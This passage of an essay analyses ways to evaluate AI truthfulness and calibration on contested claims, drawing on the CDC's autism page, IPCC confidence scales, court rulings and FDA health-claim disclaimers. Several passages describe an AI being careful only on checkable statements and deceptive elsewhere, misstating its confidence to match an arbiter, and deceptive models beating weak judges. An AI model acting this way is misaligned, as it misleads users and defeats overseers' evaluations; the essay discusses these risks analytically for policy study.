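The CDC revised the page again in July 2026, adding that scientists "have not identified the root causes" of autism. NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* describes the change as an olive branch to Senator Bill Cassidy, who then agreed to support the president's nominee for CDC director. The wording that an arbiter would have used as a target had become part of a negotiation over a Senate vote. The page still cited a hepatitis B vaccine study that its publisher had retracted in May, and Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that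 it still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based.

An arbiter could choose a more independent body, such as the National Academies. That would have worked better here, but someone still has to decide what the body's reports imply. The CDC and the Academies drew opposite conclusions from the same 2012 report.

### Expert consensus

An evaluator could rely on specialists as a group instead of one agency. The best-developed system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Under its 2010 guidance, IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They combine these into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use fixed phrases such as "likely" (at least 66%),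 "very likely" (at least 90%) and "virtually certain" (at least 99%).

The confidence levels in IPCC reports give evaluators ready-made targets for thousands of claims. For *ClimateX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth collected 8,094 statements from these reports and asked language models to name the confidence level that experts had assigned to each. The models were right at most 47% of the time, and they consistently overstated the experts' confidence in statements rated low or medium. Those models are now old, but an evaluator could repeat the test on current ones.

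The IPCC's scale has limits as an answer key. Under the guidance, confidence levels should not be read as probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from "medium confidence". IPCC authors also use their own judgement when they combine evidence and agreement. And most disputes have no equivalent of the IPCC. If a survey found that 60% of labour economists thought minimum wages reduced employment, the claim would not necessarily have a 60% probability of being true. The economists might all rely on the same flawed dataset, or the minority might have better evidence.

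California tried to enforce a consensus without any such system. Its law AB 2098, which took effect in January 2023, made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give patients misinformation about COVID-19. The law defined misinformation as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". Six doctors and two organisations sued. Later that month, in *Høeg v. Newsom*, Judge William Shubb barred the state from enforcing the law against them and the people they represented, because the definition was too vague. He listed what the law left open about a "contemporary scientific consensus":

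- who determines whether one exists;
- whose agreement counts, for example that of practising doctors, researchers, professional organisations or health officials;
- whether they must agree in California, in the United States or worldwide;
- whether a plurality, a majority or a supermajority is enough;
- how recent the agreement must be;
- which sources a doctor should consult to find out.

The state's lawyers replied that some things are plainly settled, for instance that a virus causes measles. Judge Shubb answered that the law dealt with a new disease, and that scientific conclusions about it kept changing. He also pointed out that judges had looked for consensus in very different places, including professional bodies, federal agencies, foreign studies and the State of California.

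The decision is a weaker precedent than it may appear. It was a preliminary ruling, and the judge also objected to the definition's garbled grammar. Another federal court had refused to block the same law, according to the *Order Dismissing Case as Moot* in that case. California then repealed AB 2098, so the Ninth Circuit never decided in *McDonald v. Lawson* (2024) whether the law was constitutional.

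Still, the judge's questions also apply to a standard for AI. A certifier could answer them in advance, for example by counting a claim as settled if 90% of specialists accepted it in a survey from the past two years. That would cure the vagueness, but the certifier would have a lot of control over which claims count as settled, because it would choose the specialists and word the survey. A test for knowing deception avoids these questions. Judge Shubb noted that AB 2098 required an intent to mislead for "disinformation" but not for "misinformation", and that another court had thought such requirements made a law less vague.

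### Majority labels

Researchers who build test sets often ask several people to label each item and take the majority's answer as correct. This works when nearly everyone agrees. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, measured what happens when more of the labelers disagree.

Burleigh, who works at the education non-profit Khan Academy, used 2,100 decisions about whether students' explanations of maths problems met a marking criterion. Three expert annotators judged each one, and Burleigh treated the majority answer as the ground truth. All three agreed on 1,887 and split two to one on the other 213. Three small language models then made the same decisions and stated how likely they were to be right.

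| Model | Calibration error, unanimous | Calibration error, split | AUC, unanimous | AUC, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.778 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 | 0.720 | 0.512 |

All three models had much higher calibration error on the split decisions. A small part of the increase may come from the smaller number of decisions, since chance differences inflate the measure in small samples. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell from 91% on the unanimous decisions to 83% on the split ones. Burleigh considers the models' uncertainty on the split decisions at least partly appropriate, because the majority label is an imperfect guide to the right answer.

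Scoring against majority labels can penalise an AI for describing a disagreement accurately. Suppose an AI gives 67% to the majority's answer whenever the annotators split two to one. The answer key counts the majority as right every time, so the AI appears to be 33 percentage points underconfident, even though its figure matches the split. The evaluator could fix this by using the share of annotators who chose each answer as the target, but the test would then measure how well the AI predicts opinion. If two-thirds of the annotators believed a falsehood, an AI that gave the falsehood 67% would score best.

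Burleigh's annotators marked maths explanations, and the study included only criteria on which they had agreed substantially overall. Political claims would probably split annotators more often, and would make the choice of annotators more important. An answer key based on majority votes can turn a moderate imbalance among annotators into a completely one-sided result. If 60% of annotators accepted every claim that favoured one party and 40% accepted every claim that favoured the other, the majority of a large panel would side with the first party every time.

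### Later events

An evaluator who waits for an event to settle a claim doesn't need to trust experts, officials or annotators. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets work this way. Somebody writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, the AI gives a probability, and the evaluator scores that probability after the deadline.

It is hard to turn a contested claim into a question with a checkable answer. An evaluator could ask an AI how likely it is that teenage employment in a particular state will fall by at least 2% in the year after a minimum wage increase, and official statistics will eventually show whether it did. But a recession could also lower employment, and a boom could raise it despite the higher wage, so the result wouldn't settle whether the wage increase reduced employment. Similarly, a question about whether the CDC will restore its old wording by a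 certain date is easy to settle, but it tests what an AI knows about the CDC, not about vaccines.

People can also dispute what happened. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on Polymarket's disputed outcomes, and they decided that he had not worn one. Trading on the question exceeded $200 million, and critics complained that voters could have bet on the result themselves. Everyone could see the same photographs, so the dispute was about what "suit" meant and who had the right to decide.

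Most questions about election results or published statistics are much easier to settle. Later events remain the best check on an arbiter who sets unreasonable targets, but they can only test the parts of a dispute that someone can turn into a prediction.

### Methods that need no answer key

Some tests compare an AI's answers with each other, or with those of other AIs, so nobody has to know which answer is right.

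A consistency check relies on the rules of probability. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Write several logically related claims, such as a claim and its negation, or a claim and a stronger version of it.
2. Ask the AI for the probability of each claim in a separate conversation.
3. Check whether the answers obey the rules. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, and a stronger claim can't be more probable than a weaker one that follows from it.
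4. Measure the size of any violation.

Suppose an AI gives 65% to the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce employment and 50% to the claim that it would not. If the AI were willing to bet at those odds, a trader could sell it a ticket for each claim, each paying $1 if the claim is true. The trader would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whichever claim was true, and the guaranteed profit of 15 cents measures how inconsistent the two probabilities are.

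Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They found that forecasters with more consistent answers tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Inconsistency can therefore give early warning of poor forecasts. But consistency can't replace checking answers against the truth, because an AI that gives 95% to a false claim and 5% to its negation is perfectly consistent.

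Peer prediction scores an AI by how much its answer helps predict other AIs' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A source gives the answer being scored, a target answers the same question, and an expert predicts the target's answer.

1. The source and the target answer the question separately.
2. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's.
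3. The expert reads the source's answer and makes a new estimate.
4. The source's score depends on how much the estimate improved. The evaluator repeats this with other questions and other models in each role, and averages the scores.

One way to write the score is

Score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 40% to 60%, the source scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%, the source scores about −0.29. An honest, well-informed answer should help the expert because the target is describing the same world.

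*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* used these scores as rewards to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made less truthful. The model recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

In the Bayesian truth serum, an older version of peer prediction, people give their own answer and guess how others will answer. The method favours answers that are more common than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicted, so the method selects it.

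The same reasoning can favour a falsehood on politically disputed claims. Suppose 20% of the public believes that vaccines cause autism, but people guess on average that only 10% do. The belief is then more common than expected, so the method would reward it.

Peer prediction between AIs has a related weakness, because models trained on similar text will share mistakes, and a shared mistake helps predict other models' answers as well as a shared truth does. If every model reversed its answer to every question, their answers would predict one another just as well. An AI that had discovered something the others didn't know might gain nothing from saying so. The evaluator also has to choose the peers, and one who chose nine of ten from developers in one country would probably reward that country's conventional wisdom.

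### Carrying scores over from settled questions

An evaluator could test an AI only on settled questions. If the AI is well calibrated on thousands of them in economics, the evaluator might trust it when it assigns 65% to a contested claim about the minimum wage. This is the most attractive option for the proposal because the evaluator would not need a view on the minimum wage, but it works only if calibration on settled questions carries over to contested ones.

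The evidence for that is mixed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models had difficulty staying calibrated on them. The biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues were more encouraging about calibration, but not about discrimination.

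Burleigh's results come closest to testing whether calibration carries over from settled to disputed questions, because the task and the models stayed the same and only the experts' agreement varied. The models' confidence was a much poorer guide on the disputed decisions, but we can't tell from the scores whether the models judged those decisions badly or the majority labelled them badly. Any test of this kind has the same problem, because it requires known answers to the contested claims, and those are missing.

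Evaluators can partly avoid deciding the ground truth themselves by using disputes that have since been settled. For example, many doctors in the 1980s doubted that bacteria caused most stomach ulcers, but later research confirmed it. An evaluator could train a model only on text written before such disputes ended, ask it about several hundred of the disputed claims, and score its responses against today's answers. Current chatbots were trained on text that includes the outcomes, so the test would need a specially trained model, whose calibration might differ from that of commercial chatbots. Settled disputes may also have been easier to resolve than those that have lasted for decades.

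A certifier could at least test an AI in many subjects and report the worst result as well as the average. If the AI were badly overconfident in two subjects out of twenty, people shouldn't assume that it was calibrated on a contested subject such as the minimum wage.

### What a sentence claims

Before scoring a sentence against any of these sources, the evaluator has to decide what the sentence claims. "Vaccines do not cause autism" could mean that no vaccine has ever contributed to autism in any child. No study could establish this, because a study can always miss a tiny effect in a rare group of children, so it would be overconfident to call it certain. Doctors normally use the sentence to mean that extensive research has found no link and that there is no good reason to believe in one. That claim has very strong support. The CDC could call the sentence unsupported in its revision only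 by reading it much more strictly than most speakers intend it.

The replacement has the opposite problem. It is literally true that studies have not ruled out every possible effect of infant vaccines, just as they have not ruled out that reading novels causes some rare disease. But a worried parent who reads it on a government website will probably take it as a warning. Whether it passes therefore depends on whether the evaluator scores the literal words or the impression they give.

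Economic claims have the same ambiguity. An AI might be 95% confident that raising the minimum wage causes at least one person to lose a job, 65% confident that it lowers total employment, and 20% confident that it lowers employment by more than 2%. If the AI writes that a higher minimum wage "probably leads to job losses", an arbiter could call the sentence underconfident, well judged or overconfident, depending on which of the three claims the arbiter thinks it means.

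An evaluator can limit this discretion by asking the AI to restate its claim precisely, with quantities and dates, and scoring the restatement. But the AI might restate a bold claim as a modest one that almost nobody would have understood from the original. To prevent that, the evaluator could show the original sentence to readers from different political camps and ask what they took it to mean. If the camps disagree, the evaluator could report a score for each reading instead of choosing one. Polymarket's token holders didn't have that option, because a bet on a suit has to pay one side or the other.

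### Evaluators who know less than the AI

Suppose an arbiter relies on the published studies to set 65% as the probability an AI should give that minimum wages reduce employment. An AI reads every study of the minimum wage, finds a coding error in the dataset behind the most influential ones, and lowers its probability to 30%. It would lose points on the arbiter's test even though it was right to revise its estimate.

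If the AI can point to the error, the arbiter can check it and revise the target. This gets harder as the AI's reasons get longer and more technical. An arbiter who can't follow the argument can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the AI has found an error in the literature or is badly mistaken. The benchmark AIs that Evans and colleagues proposed would help with an ordinary product, because the arbiter could check whether comparable systems reached the same conclusion. They wouldn't help with the most capable AI of its time, which may be the only one able to find the error.

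A capable AI could also predict which statements an evaluator can check, then be careful with those and careless or deceptive with the rest. Its test scores would be excellent, but they would be weak evidence about its answers on the claims where readers most need help.

Peer prediction may reduce this problem because the expert only has to predict answers, not judge them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method resisted deception better as the gap in size between the expert and the other models grew. Language models used as ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. These results are encouraging for a regulator with limited resources. But the experiments could confirm the method's success only on questions with known answers, and on contested claims even the strongest models may share the same error.

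### Credibility with the arbiter

These difficulties lead to a more general argument that such standards reward AIs for being credible to the arbiter rather than for being right. An arbiter can compare a statement only with the evidence and authorities it accepts. Developers will train their AIs to pass, and the surest way to pass is to predict what the arbiter will accept. An AI trained this way will learn the arbiter's mistakes along with whatever the arbiter gets right.

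The Brier score is designed to reward an AI for stating its true probability, but it does so only if the answer key is correct. If an arbiter supplies the answers, the AI does best by stating the probability that the arbiter will mark the claim true. Suppose an AI is 90% sure of a claim but sees only a 30% chance that the arbiter will accept it. Its expected score is 0.57 if it says 90% and 0.21 if it says 30%. Lower scores are better, so the AI would be rewarded for hiding its own view.

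The CDC's revision shows how hard this would be to notice. Before November 2025, an AI that followed the medical evidence on vaccines and one that followed the CDC would have given the same answer about autism, so no test based on the CDC's page could have told them apart. After the revision, only the AI that followed the CDC would still have passed, and a certificate of "truthfulness" would have made the public trust it more.

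Proponents of truthfulness standards can reply that courts, scientific journals and school exams also reward people for convincing an authority and are still much better than nothing. This is a fair point where the authority is competent and can discover its mistakes. Forecasts meet that condition. But in disputes that no event will settle, the arbiter's mistakes could last indefinitely, especially if scientists and officials come to rely on AIs that learned them in training.

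The honesty test offers some protection. An AI that says a claim is 30% likely but internally puts it at 90% is misreporting its view, and an evaluator with access to the model could detect this. To pass both the honesty and calibration tests, a developer would have to make the model believe what the arbiter believes, which current training methods can do for plausible claims.

### Calibration and official positions in Claude's constitution

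Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to match its certainty to the evidence and to reason soundly, even where the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. A model that followed these instructions would have kept saying that vaccines do not cause autism after the CDC changed its page, because the evidence had not changed.

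The passage combines two requirements that an outside evaluator would have to check differently. The first is that Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. An evaluator can test this without an answer key by comparing Claude's wording with its internal confidence. The second is that Claude's confidence should rest on evidence and sound reasoning. To test this on a contested claim, the evaluator would need an independent view of what the evidence supports.

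On politically sensitive topics, Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate and to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Each time a user asks about vaccines, the climate or wages, Claude therefore has to judge whether a consensus exists. That means deciding whose agreement counts and how much is enough, the same questions Judge Shubb put to California. The constitution leaves these decisions to Claude, whose judgement Anthropic shapes through its choice of training data and rewards.

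This passage is easier to defend as one company's policy for its own product than as a general rule. Users who distrust Anthropic's judgement can use another chatbot, and a government that takes control of its health agency doesn't automatically control Claude's answers. But if a regulator copied the passage into law, its officials would have to decide whether an AI that contradicted the CDC had reasoned soundly. A supporter and a critic of the agency could reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

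## Allowing any view if it carries a caveat

An arbiter who cannot settle a contested claim could still let an AI take either side, provided the AI does not sound too sure. The reply to the censorship objection depends on a rule like this, because one of its premises is that an AI can still express any view. The rule would permit almost any statement, but a view that an AI may state only with visible doubt could lose much of its force, or readers could ignore the doubt.

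### What the rule permits

Evans and colleagues proposed a rule for unsettled questions that would let an AI argue either that minimum wages reduce employment or that they don't, as long as it hedged. On settled questions, an AI could state the accepted answer without hedging, but would need a caveat to contradict it. In their example, an AI says that the Earth seems flat to it, but that most people, including almost every scientist, disagree.

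Evans and colleagues want to protect dissent even on settled questions because evaluators can be wrong about those too, and people often discover that a consensus is mistaken by exploring alternatives to it. Under the caveat rule, an AI that disagreed with a mistaken evaluator would have to sound less confident but could still make its case. They accept that this would do some harm, since an AI with good grounds for confidence could not express that confidence.

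They also think an AI can be useful on an unsettled question without answering it. It could report every survey of economists on the minimum wage, or summarise the main arguments, and evaluators could check those statements as usual. Such an AI could still cherry-pick, but a user could ask what it had left out.

The rule doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and its two example sentences about minimum wages differ in content as well as confidence. The acceptable one says only that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment *substantially* in *most* places, which is a weaker claim than the flat denial. Someone who believes that minimum wages never reduce employment would want an AI to be able to say, "I think minimum wages never reduce employment, though most economists disagree." If an arbiter accepted only the weaker claim, the AI couldn't express the stronger view, however modestly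 it put it.

### Probabilistic and unconfident claims

An AI can admit that it might be wrong and still sound too sure of itself. Evans and colleagues imagine one that claims to have considered all the relevant evidence and concludes that God is "exactly 72% likely to exist". The claim is probabilistic, because it leaves a 28% chance of error, but it is also confident. It implies that new evidence would hardly change the estimate, so the reader has little reason to look elsewhere. An unconfident claim encourages readers to consult other sources instead of deferring to the AI.

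Suppose two AIs give a 65% probability that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. One has read three studies and might drop to 40% after reading a fourth. The other has read hundreds and expects no single study to move its estimate by more than a percentage point. Only the first has a strong reason to send the reader to other sources.

Evaluators could fault a confident probability for being too high or too low, unless it was closer to their own figure than the benchmark AIs' probability was. For example, if the evaluators put a claim at 80% and the benchmark AIs put it at 60%, an AI that said 70% would not be negligent. With an unconfident claim, however, lowering the confidence always makes a finding of negligence less likely. The Brier score, by contrast, penalises too little confidence as well as too much.

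This creates a problem for an AI that has good reason to disagree with the experts, like the one that found a coding error in an influential minimum wage dataset. Suppose it is 90% sure that the usual reading of the studies is wrong. If it says so, an evaluator who trusts those studies may call it negligent. If it writes "it seems to me", it passes, but it understates its confidence, which would count against it in an honesty test that covered degrees of belief. The AI could instead say that it is 90% sure, that most economists disagree, and that readers should check the dataset. This would invite scrutiny without pretending to be less sure. To make the caveat rule compatible with the honesty test, an arbiter would have to accept statements like this.

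### Too many caveats, or too few

Evans and colleagues foresaw that the rule could lead AIs to surround every statement with caveats, which users would learn to ignore as they ignore a company's terms of service. They expected the market to limit this. Unlike terms of service, which people see once, caveats would appear in every conversation and irritate users, so developers would have a reason to remove unnecessary ones. Users who wanted a trustworthy AI might also prefer one that rarely hedged, because its statements without caveats would have to be more accurate to comply with the rule.

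So far, language models have mostly hedged too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. This is consistent with developers believing that users dislike hedging. But those developers faced no penalty for overconfidence. If a regulator fined companies for flat statements and never for hedged ones, companies could easily avoid fines by adding the same sentence of doubt to every answer, which would tell readers as little as giving 55% to every claim.

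Caveats could also depend on who is asking. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is severe or when the user's words suggest anxiety. If caveats follow the same pattern, a frightened parent asking about a vaccine would get fewer of them than a calm one. An evaluator could test for this by asking the same question in both tones.

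Evans and colleagues also warn that caveats may not protect people from a highly skilled deceiver. An AI could hedge every sentence and still mislead people by choosing vivid anecdotes and putting the inconvenient studies last. They suggest requiring an AI that contradicts the consensus to state the consensus position. They also suggest that users ask the AI follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. An AI that had left out important evidence would then have to admit it or tell a much plainer lie. An evaluator with no opinion on the topic could test the answer by paying people to do the research and counting how many changed their minds. However, follow-up questions protect only users who are suspicious enough to ask them.

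### How readers respond to hedged answers

Whether caveats work depends on how people act on them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how users scrutinise chatbot answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act on an answer. A good caveat would make people rely less on wrong answers without putting them off right ones.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites work by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) in which how much people relied on an AI depended on how confident it appeared. Reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve people's accuracy, trust and satisfaction. But people who follow an AI's caveats benefit only if the AI hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

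The form of the warning can change its effect, and even reverse it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a language model that displayed its uncertainty at one of three levels of detail:

- **Individual tokens**, the words or pieces of words that a model produces. People agreed with the AI more often, and the researchers concluded that such cues can make people accept answers without helping them to detect errors.
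- **Relations**, meaning the connections that the answer asserts between things. People clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty information, although they did not agree with it more often.
- **The whole output.** People became less confident in their own final answers. The relation-level display had this effect too, but the token-level display did not.

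Marking a few words as doubtful may have made the rest look checked, which would explain the first result. The drop in searching is a more serious problem for the caveat rule, because an unconfident claim is supposed to send readers to other sources. People in this experiment seem to have relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking. The experiment doesn't show that caveats fail in general, since a plain sentence such as "many economists disagree" may work differently from these displays. Given these results, though, an arbiter should test a form of caveat on readers before requiring it.

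### The burden on the side that has to hedge

If caveats do lower belief, requiring them from only one side disadvantages that side. Suppose a reader starts at 50% on whether minimum wages cost jobs. A flat statement multiplies her odds for a claim by 4, and a hedged one by 1.5. She reads a flat statement that they do cost jobs and a hedged statement that they don't. Her odds for job losses are now 4 to 1.5, or about 73%. If both statements had been hedged, or both flat, she would have stayed at 50%.

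That shift is an improvement if the evidence for job losses is stronger. If it isn't, the rule has moved her 23 points towards one side of an open question, even though both sides were free to speak. If readers ignore caveats, she stays at 50% in every case. The rule then burdens nobody, but it also fails to protect readers from the flat-Earth AI.

In its original form, the rule is fairer than this example suggests, because it requires both sides to hedge on unsettled questions. It exempts one side only when evaluators call a question settled. A defender can therefore say an honest arbiter would burden only weakly supported views. Critics would answer that they worry about a dishonest arbiter, who could declare the minimum wage question settled while technically still allowing every opposing argument. Even that would do less damage than a ban, because people could still read the opposing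 arguments, follow their reasoning and repeat them elsewhere without the caveat.

### False balance

Hedging can mislead people when the evidence is strong. Suppose an AI writes, "Vaccines probably don't cause autism, though some people disagree." Some people do disagree, and "probably" leans the right way. But if readers take "probably" to mean 70%, the AI has made a very well-supported conclusion sound only moderately likely. This is false balance, presenting a lopsided dispute as if the two sides had similar support. An AI can also create it without hedging, by giving each side three paragraphs.

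The caveat rule doesn't prevent false balance, because it always makes expressing less confidence safer for the developer. A developer who feared penalties could have its AI say "many people disagree" about the minimum wage, evolution and the shape of the Earth. Each statement would be true, but readers couldn't tell from them how different the three disputes are.

A more specific caveat would help. The caveat in the flat-Earth example is that almost every scientist disagrees, so a reader learns roughly how opinion is divided. An AI could also say why people disagree, for instance that studies of a minimum wage used different comparison groups. If an arbiter required such details only when an AI contradicts a consensus, somebody would have to decide whether a consensus exists. The AI could still express the contrary view, though, which a correctness standard would not allow.

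An arbiter could also penalise too little confidence. That would penalise the evasive sentence about vaccines, but also an AI that sincerely doubted the consensus and said so modestly. Evans and colleagues chose to protect the modest dissenter, even though this lets some unwarranted doubt go unpenalised. That seems right for a rule with penalties, because a mistaken arbiter does more harm by forbidding doubt than by tolerating it. Developers could still train their own models to avoid false balance.

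### Health claims and the First Amendment

American regulators have applied a version of the caveat rule for more than two decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which health claims companies may print on food and dietary supplements, such as a claim that a vitamin reduces the risk of cancer. In the 1990s it allowed a claim only if there was "significant scientific agreement" that the evidence supported it. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who marketed supplements, asked to make four claims, about antioxidant vitamins, fibre, omega-3 fatty acids and folic acid. The FDA found the evidence inconclusive and refused. It also refused to allow the claims with disclaimers, because it doubted shoppers could tell preliminary claims from established ones.

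In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA, holding that the First Amendment favours disclosure over suppression, even for commercial speech such as labels. The FDA later summarised the decision as meaning that it may not reject a potentially misleading claim unless it reasonably determines that no disclaimer would fix the problem.

The judges suggested some disclaimers. Most of the research on antioxidants had tested foods that contain the vitamins, so the label could include a note that something else in those foods might be responsible for the effect. This is a good caveat because it identifies the weakness in the evidence. For folic acid, they suggested simply calling the evidence inconclusive. If the agency worried that shoppers would assume it had endorsed a claim, it could require the words "The FDA does not approve this claim."

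The court still let the FDA ban a claim outright if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or was of better quality. FDA Law Blog's *To Disclaim or Ban Outright* (2011) describes how a later court applied this to claims about vitamins C and E. If no evidence supported a claim, or the evidence against it was stronger, the FDA could ban it without first studying whether a disclaimer would work. To ban a claim with some credible support, it needed evidence that a disclaimer would fail. The flat-Earth AI would pass the test that Evans and colleagues proposed, but a company could not save an equally weak health claim with a caveat.

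The FDA at first rejected the folic acid claim again, even with a disclaimer, and CSPI, a consumer group, praised the agency for prohibiting disclaimers "that confuse, rather than inform". In 2001 a court overturned the decision, reasoning that a lack of strong evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. In 2002 a judge overturned the FDA's refusal of the antioxidant claim after reviewing more than 150 studies and finding that nearly a third supported it.

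Companies gained a good deal from these rulings. Before *Pearson*, the agency would have kept these claims off labels for lack of scientific agreement. It still does not approve them, but it now issues letters stating that it will not act against a claim that carries the right disclaimer. Its list, *Qualified Health Claims*, includes letters on tomatoes and prostate cancer, calcium and colon cancer, and infant formula and eczema.

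### Whether shoppers understood the disclaimers

In 2003 the FDA began to sort health claims into four levels, A to D. Level A claims had significant scientific agreement and needed no disclaimer. Claims at levels B, C and D carried standard wording that expressed increasing doubt. *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims* (2005), by FDA researchers Derby and Levy, tested whether shoppers could tell the levels apart.

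The researchers interviewed 1,920 shoppers at five malls. Each shopper saw two labels, one with a disclaimer, and rated the certainty of the science from 1 to 7. Some disclaimers described the evidence in words, from "promising but not conclusive" at level B to "very limited and preliminary" at level D. Others gave it a school grade of B, C or D. The table shows how strongly the ratings followed the intended order, after the researchers converted them to standard deviations.

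| Form of disclaimer | Estimated trend in the intended direction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the claim first | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Sentence with the disclaimer first | −0.02 | 0.85 |
| School grade, explained in words | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| School grade, shown as a graphic | 0.33 | 0.002 |

Shoppers did not reliably distinguish the sentences. They did understand the order of the grades, but a B on the claim about omega-3 and heart disease, or a C on the claim about selenium and cancer, made them more certain of the science than the same claim with no disclaimer. Only the D on a claim about lycopene, a substance in tomatoes, lowered their certainty. Derby and Levy suggest that shoppers didn't realise how much evidence a claim needed to appear without a disclaimer, so a B or a C implied stronger evidence than they had assumed.

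Disclaimers with appropriate grades also did not significantly reduce shoppers' belief that a food would protect them from the disease. This is close to a test of persuasion, so the result suggests that the caveats did not make the claims less persuasive.

More explanation did not solve the problem either. Some shoppers read a one-page summary of the research before seeing a label that mentioned only the nutrient. Even when the summary stressed major weaknesses, they rated the evidence no weaker than shoppers who read a bare health claim did. This result is relevant to AI because a chatbot has room for a page of explanation. But users can also question a chatbot, which shoppers can't do with a label.

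These shoppers looked at familiar foods in 2005, so the numbers may not apply to political claims from an AI. But the study shows that an arbiter can carefully match caveats to the evidence and still fail to tell readers how strong that evidence is, or even make them more confident. The FDA abandoned the four levels in 2009 and now words each disclaimer separately.

### Selenium and the disclaimer that replaced the claim

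Once companies could make weakly supported claims with disclaimers, they began to dispute the disclaimers' wording. In 2003 the FDA allowed a claim that selenium may reduce the risk of certain cancers, with a statement that the evidence was "limited and not conclusive". Supplement sellers and campaigners later proposed claims about particular cancers, and most of these claims described the evidence as "convincing but not yet conclusive".

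For prostate cancer, the FDA replaced that description with a count of the studies. Two weak studies suggested a benefit, while four stronger ones and three weak ones did not. The agency concluded that selenium supplements were "highly unlikely" to reduce the risk.

The sellers sued, and in *Alliance for Natural Health US v. Sebelius* (2010) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the FDA had wrongly replaced their claim instead of qualifying it. The judge wrote that the agency's wording "effectively negates any relationship" between selenium and the risk of prostate cancer. Such wording might be suitable if there were no credible evidence, but the FDA admitted that there was some. The judge told the agency to consider attaching a short, accurate disclaimer to the sellers' own claim.

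The ruling helps critics of the caveat rule because it shows that an official who can no longer ban a view may try to make speakers contradict it, but it also helps defenders because the judge caught the official doing so. The FDA had counted one study as showing no significant relationship between selenium and prostate cancer, although the study reported a significant link between higher selenium levels and a lower risk of advanced cancer. The agency said the link appeared only when the researchers compared the highest of five groups with the lowest. But it had dismissed a different study for showing no difference between five such groups, and the judge called this inconsistency unreasonable.

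But the judge had to examine the research to find that inconsistency. The sellers had complained about words such as "highly unlikely", and nobody could tell whether those words were fair without deciding what the nine studies showed. Anyone judging caveats on claims about the minimum wage would face the same difficulty.

### Green tea and the meaning of "credible"

Fleminger, a green tea company, wanted to claim that drinking green tea may reduce the risk of breast or prostate cancer, and to describe the evidence as "credible but limited". The FDA allowed the claim but required the company to add that the agency "does not agree that green tea may reduce that risk" because there was very little scientific evidence for the claim.

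In *Fleminger, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled partly for each side. For breast cancer, one weaker study had found a benefit and two stronger ones had not. For prostate cancer, two small studies had reached opposite results. The judge accepted "very little scientific evidence" as a fair description of this evidence, but she struck the statement that the FDA does not agree because it immediately followed the claim and negated it.

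Much of the case was about the word "credible". The FDA's guidance used "credible evidence" for the minimum a company needs to make a qualified claim, so Fleminger argued that its claim only repeated the agency's language. The judge looked the word up in a dictionary and concluded that ordinary shoppers would take it to mean reasonable grounds for belief. Under the guidance it could mean almost negligible support, and the agency considered it highly unlikely that green tea had the effect. The phrase could therefore mislead shoppers even when it was accurate in the agency's sense.

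The judge also held that the FDA did not need a consumer study to justify its choice of disclaimer. Earlier courts had asked for such evidence when the agency wanted to ban a claim outright, but she saw less need for it when the company could still make the claim. The agency therefore had more freedom to decide how a company must express doubt than to decide whether it could make a claim. This matters to the critics because the FDA had argued that disclaimers must let shoppers distinguish very weak evidence from somewhat stronger evidence, and Derby and Levy had found that shoppers did not reliably do so from sentences.

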